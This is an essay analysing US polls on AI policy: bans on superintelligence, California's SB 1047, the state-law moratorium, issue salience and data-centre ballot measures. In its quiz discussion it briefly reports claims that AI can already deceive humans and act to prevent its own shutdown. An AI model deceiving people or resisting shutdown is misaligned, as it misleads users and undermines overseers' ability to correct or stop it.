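The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a poll the institute commissioned that autumn. In it, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. An approach labelled "Regulation like software" also ranked above the pause. The 64% therefore measures how many people found a pause acceptable, not how many preferred it to strictly regulated development.

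### FLI's poll on superhuman AI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. Elsey and Moss, by contrast, doubted that year that more extreme positions on AI would have much mass appeal.

For FLI's more detailed poll, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, such as scientific discovery and strategic planning. The description added that many researchers believed such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. When respondents then rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason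 to develop it, and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) takes its headline figure from a question about how AI development should proceed, and sorts the answers into three groups. People were "not bought in" if they thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. They were "bought in" if they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. An "ambiguous" group fell between the two.

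| View on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The 64% combines the first two rows. Both groups oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions, but one wants a permanent ban and the other would allow development in the right circumstances. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, 17% said it should never be developed and 40% said it should be developed only once it is safe.

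FLI published the poll alongside a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, described the poll as showing 64% agreement with the statement. But the answers that make up the 64% did not include the public buy-in condition, and 30% of respondents wanted something stricter than the statement.

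People can also interpret the safety condition differently. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the statement because he could not see how research could continue in practice under an "until proven safe" rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. Some poll respondents may likewise have imagined a safety test that companies could pass in a year or two, while others may have imagined a standard no company could ever meet.

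FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went beyond the 64% figure, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. His figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". It therefore includes the ambiguous 16%, a few per cent who gave no classifiable answer, and the roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and might well be content with companies competing to build it. The poll supports the weaker claim that few Americans want maximum speed and nearly two-thirds want no superhuman AI until it is safe, if ever.

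The poll also gives mixed evidence on whether ignorance drives the opposition. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers were not bought in, against 49% of low scorers. This is limited evidence that better-informed people are more cautious, because the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. A high score therefore partly measures whether someone has heard worrying news about AI. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than adults overall.

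### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". The bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent the development of superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

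A week later, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

The question asked about the temporary pause and the permanent ban together, so the 68% is hard to interpret. Voters who wanted a pause until a new federal regulator had set rules, but disliked permanent bans, had to accept or reject both. So did voters who feared superintelligence but wanted ordinary AI development to continue. Support for the ban alone would be lower than 68% if many of these voters said yes because of the half they liked, and higher if many said no because of the half they disliked. Separate questions would have measured support for each policy.

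### What the ban would cover

Bryson Gillette ran another poll on the subject in late September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. The poll, published in October, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

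| Poll | The AI in question | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Smarter than humans | Support a ban | 63% |
| FLI, 2025 | Significantly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Never build it, or only once safe and controllable | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Smarter than humans | Companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
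| Data for Progress, September 2026 | In the bill: able to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown | Support a ban and a pause together | 68% |
| Mousicos, October 2026 | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | Oppose companies building it | 58% |

The two highest figures come from polls that included human control in the proposal. Sanders's definition describes superintelligence as uncontrollable, so anyone who supported building it would have to favour a machine that nobody can switch off. AIPI's statement makes control a condition, and its agree/disagree format also tends to inflate agreement. The October 2026 definition covers only ability, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether humans would stay in control.

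The lower figure in October is not evidence that opposition weakened after FLI's poll. People can also oppose construction by companies without supporting a ban. They might accept a government project, or dislike what the companies are doing without wanting a law against it.

Polls have sometimes found much less opposition when they asked about building advanced AI without attaching any conditions. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports that 31% of Americans supported developing such AI, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. Opposition has very likely grown since then, but the neutral option may also have lowered the share opposed.

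### A ban against other options

Support for a ban changes most when respondents can choose regulation instead. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI interprets the first result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition, and the second result supports that reading. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

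The comparison somewhat favoured the standards, because their safeguards on bioweapons and human control promised much of the protection that might lead someone to want a ban. Voters who doubted that any standard could provide this protection could express that doubt only by choosing the ban. AIPI's ban was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it would have stopped even a modestly better chatbot. A ban that allowed such products might get more than 21% support against mandatory standards.

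## Polls on particular bills, and how much voters care

A bill is harder to poll on than a pause or a ban, because few people have read it and the pollster has to summarize many pages of law in a few sentences. What the summary includes can determine whether most respondents support or oppose the bill.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers that spend more than $100 million on training an AI model to make safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused or imminently threatened harm, if the developer had ignored its plan or fallen short of industry best practices. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

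AIPI found 59% support for the bill in July 2024, 65% in early August and 70% later that month, according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. The Chamber's poll began four days after AIPI's early August poll ended, and both surveyed about 1,000 Californians online, yet support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll. Wording made far less difference in YouGov's questions about a pause, but those all described the same proposal, whereas AIPI and the Chamber in effect described different bills.

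*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the Chamber's questions in order. The first questions were neutral, asking how much people had heard about AI and whether they viewed it positively (33%) or negatively (26%). The next question stated that California had long led the world in technology, that many people expected AI to benefit consumers, and that experts estimated it could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60%. Respondents then rated how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% chose "very" or "somewhat" important. Before asking about SB 1047, the survey had prompted respondents to think about what the state could lose, but not about any risk from AI.

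The Chamber then described a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed". The bill did provide for a regulator, but its role was to oversee compliance with the bill's safety requirements. The Chamber also warned that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". A small startup is unlikely to spend $100 million on training, which The American Prospect said was more than the estimated cost of any known model. The question also omitted that the attorney general could sue only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Finally, the Chamber argued that such rules could drive companies and jobs out of California, and asked respondents for their view "given everything you just read". The question included no argument for the bill and didn't contain the word "safety".

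A Chamber spokesperson said the question took its language directly from the bill and highlighted the financial penalties. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The poll still suggests that many Californians, though not a majority, would oppose an AI law that fined small startups for disobeying officials.

AIPI's wording was fairer, but it also favoured the bill's supporters. The July questionnaire, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described a law that would make companies run safety tests and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". Few people would object to that, and the question left out the new regulator and the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. It gave both sides' arguments, including the worry about small developers.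 But the opponents' case included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound dismissive of risks such as bioweapons.

Other answers in the July poll suggest that the omissions mattered. Only 53% supported creating the regulator, while 74% supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities. On the more practical question of how their state representatives should vote, 47% wanted a vote for the bill, 15% wanted a vote against it and 38% were unsure, so some of the 59% who supported the bill did not back a vote for it.

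The rise from 59% to 65% is also weak evidence that the bill gained support. Each poll had a margin of error of about 5 points, so a change of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* shows that opposition rose too, from 20% to 25%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in August.

### The poll AIPI wrote with a critic

After complaints about its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. They polled 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September 2024. The opening question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks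 and biological weapons. Given this description, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majorities of both parties in support.

Support shrank as the poll went on. After being given fuller arguments, 54% of respondents sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. A later question named people and groups on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Los Angeles Times. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. On that question, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, while 19% were unsure.

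The names may have caused part of this last drop. Between the second and third questions, the share siding with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans (46% and 47%), as one would expect if Democrats were following Pelosi or reacting against Musk. But the third question also added arguments about vague language and harm to startups, and everyone answered the questions in the same order, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the names and how much from the arguments.

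The 62% is the best single estimate of how Californians would react to a short, fair description of the bill, because someone on each side approved the wording. It does not measure what they thought before the pollster described the bill. The drop to 48% suggests that a well-publicised campaign against the bill could have pushed support below half, though supporters might still have outnumbered opponents.

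The two polls also seem to conflict on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. Both results could be accurate, since someone can prefer federal law and still want California to act if Congress doesn't. The Chamber's respondents had also just read about state bureaucrats and departing companies, which may have influenced their answers.

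### The state-law moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on states and local governments enforcing their own AI laws. A later Senate version let states regulate AI only if they gave up certain federal funds. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but that November Republican leaders considered adding a similar one to the annual defence bill.

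Much of the polling came from groups that opposed the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, surveyed 1,022 voters with the firm Echelon Insights. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed the moratorium. In the same poll, 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% is the better guide, because the statement reads like a campaign slogan and people tend to agree with statements in agree/disagree questions.

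The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had criticised the moratorium, used the plainest wording. It asked 763 voters about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", without giving arguments for either side. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% were in favour and 27% were not sure. The question fits the House text well, though by then the Senate was considering the weaker version. The institute asked about the defence bill in November, and its *Poll* shows almost the same split.

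TechNet, a trade association of technology companies that favours a single national policy, got a very different result. Its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) asked 2,065 registered voters in June to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The national policy won by 71% to 29%. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeated the question from 22 to 24 November and got the same figures. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress on 24 and 25 November, found that 52% thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not.

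| Poll | Choice in the question | Bar or national policy | State laws | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year bar in the budget bill | Not reported | 59% | Not reported |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | "Block states" for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | "Block states" through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
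| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states may make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single national standard, or a federal minimum that states can exceed | 34% | 53% | 13% |

TechNet's question gave voters the option of "a single national development policy", but the House moratorium would have stopped state laws without putting a national policy in their place. The question also left out the option of having both national and state rules, which 73% wanted in Common Sense Media's poll. In TechNet's own November poll, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Many of the 71% may therefore have imagined a national policy alongside state laws.

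TechNet asked its main question again after respondents had read statements, nearly all favouring a national policy, about China, startups and the burden of 50 sets of rules. Support rose from 71% to 76% in June and from 71% to 75% in November. TechNet's *New Poll* used the 76% figure in its headline. The statements had a modest effect, and most of the difference from other polls existed before respondents read them.

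The Demand Progress question tested TechNet's position more fairly, by asking voters whether national rules should allow stricter state laws or set a single standard. Voters preferred to allow stricter state laws by 53% to 34%, although Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. But the question came late in a slanted questionnaire, after an argument, attributed to Democrats, that blocking state laws was an "unpopular" provision. Only 1,529 people answered it, about two-thirds of the original sample, perhaps because many had quit the survey.

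In all the critics' polls, between 52% and 59% of respondents opposed a bar on state laws, even though the questions were worded differently. Support varied more, from 18% to 35%, and was higher in the two questions that had respondents choose between positions. None of the critics' main questions included the argument that conflicting state laws could slow American companies down, so the polls don't show how much that argument would reduce opposition.

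### Support and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. In a January 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 81% of voters in closely contested House districts wanted guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation (*New Polling*, 2026). But when Navigator Research asked Americans a month earlier to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI.

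That share rose to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October 2026, the largest increase for any issue Navigator tested that year. Each monthly rise is larger than chance would usually produce, assuming simple random samples of about 1,000 people. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

Concern about AI appears much lower in Gallup's long-running, open-ended question about "the most important problem facing this country today" (Gallup, 2026). AI has no category of its own in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1% between March and September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration.

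The two results are compatible because Navigator's respondents could choose five issues from a list that included AI, whereas Gallup's had to think of it themselves. Some of Gallup's respondents who named unemployment may also have been worried about AI. Together the polls suggest that by autumn 2026 about a fifth of Americans considered AI a priority when reminded of it, and that very few put it first. Gallup's pre-election poll is consistent with this, as *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

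People in politics seem to have read the public similarly. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation to be. That August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to halt AI development (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). None endorsed it, but hardly any criticised it.

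Voters who do care about AI may also not know which party to choose, since neither has a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. 31% approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI.

### Asking whether a stance would change a vote

Advocacy groups often try to show that voters care about AI by asking whether a politician's position on it would affect their votes. In Common Sense Media's poll, 52% said they were less likely to support the budget bill because of the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that most Americans would vote against candidates because of their stance on AI.

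When polls ask how a politician's position on an AI bill would affect people's votes, the answers depend heavily on whether people can say it would make no difference. AIPI offered that option in its July 2024 poll on SB 1047, and 47% chose it. Another 38% were more likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, and 16% were more likely to vote against one who did. Demand Progress did not offer the option when it asked about a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. 46% were less likely to vote for the member, 30% were more likely and 25% were not sure. Some of those who picked a side would probably have chosen "no difference" if they could.

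Party loyalty affects the answers too. Among Democrats, 47% were less likely to vote for a member who backed the bill. When Demand Progress attributed the bill to Trump and some Republicans and asked about the respondent's own Democratic member, the share rose to about 61%. Demand Progress' press release, *Poll* (2025), used the higher figure and also reported that 68% of "Independent voters" were less likely to support such a Democrat. But the pollster asked that question only of people who called themselves Democrats, so the 68% does not describe independents in general.

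These questions are poor evidence about elections. They isolate one issue, whereas a real candidate also has a party, a record and positions on other issues, such as inflation. Someone who dislikes the moratorium can answer "less likely" to express that, even if they would never vote for the other party. Testing whether the answers predict behaviour would require asking the same people how they voted after a candidate had taken the stance, which none of these polls did.

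### Real votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided against data centres in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 approved measures that limited or opposed the centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have favoured the centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

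*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data centre, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) found 85% support for making technology companies pay the full cost of data centres, after telling respondents that the projects raised energy bills, polluted and created few jobs. That wording badly slanted the poll, but its result was still right about which side had the majority.

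The ballot results are less sweeping than the count of 40 out of 41 suggests. Ohio had 21 of the measures, four of them in the city of Wilmington, and nine of the 40 were non-binding. The count also doesn't show how large the majorities were. The places that voted were not a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

The results don't measure views on AI safety either. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water and electricity use, noise, land and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) similarly attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. A company could meet most of these objections by building in another county, where it could train the same AI model. A voter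 could support a local ban while wanting powerful AI built quickly, or oppose one for the jobs and tax revenue while fearing superintelligence.

The votes show that people who oppose something connected with AI in surveys can also vote against it, at least when its costs are local and the ballot question is directly about it. There has been no comparable vote on pausing AI development. The costs and benefits of a pause are harder for voters to see, and in a congressional election, a candidate's position on it is only one of many reasons to vote for or against them.
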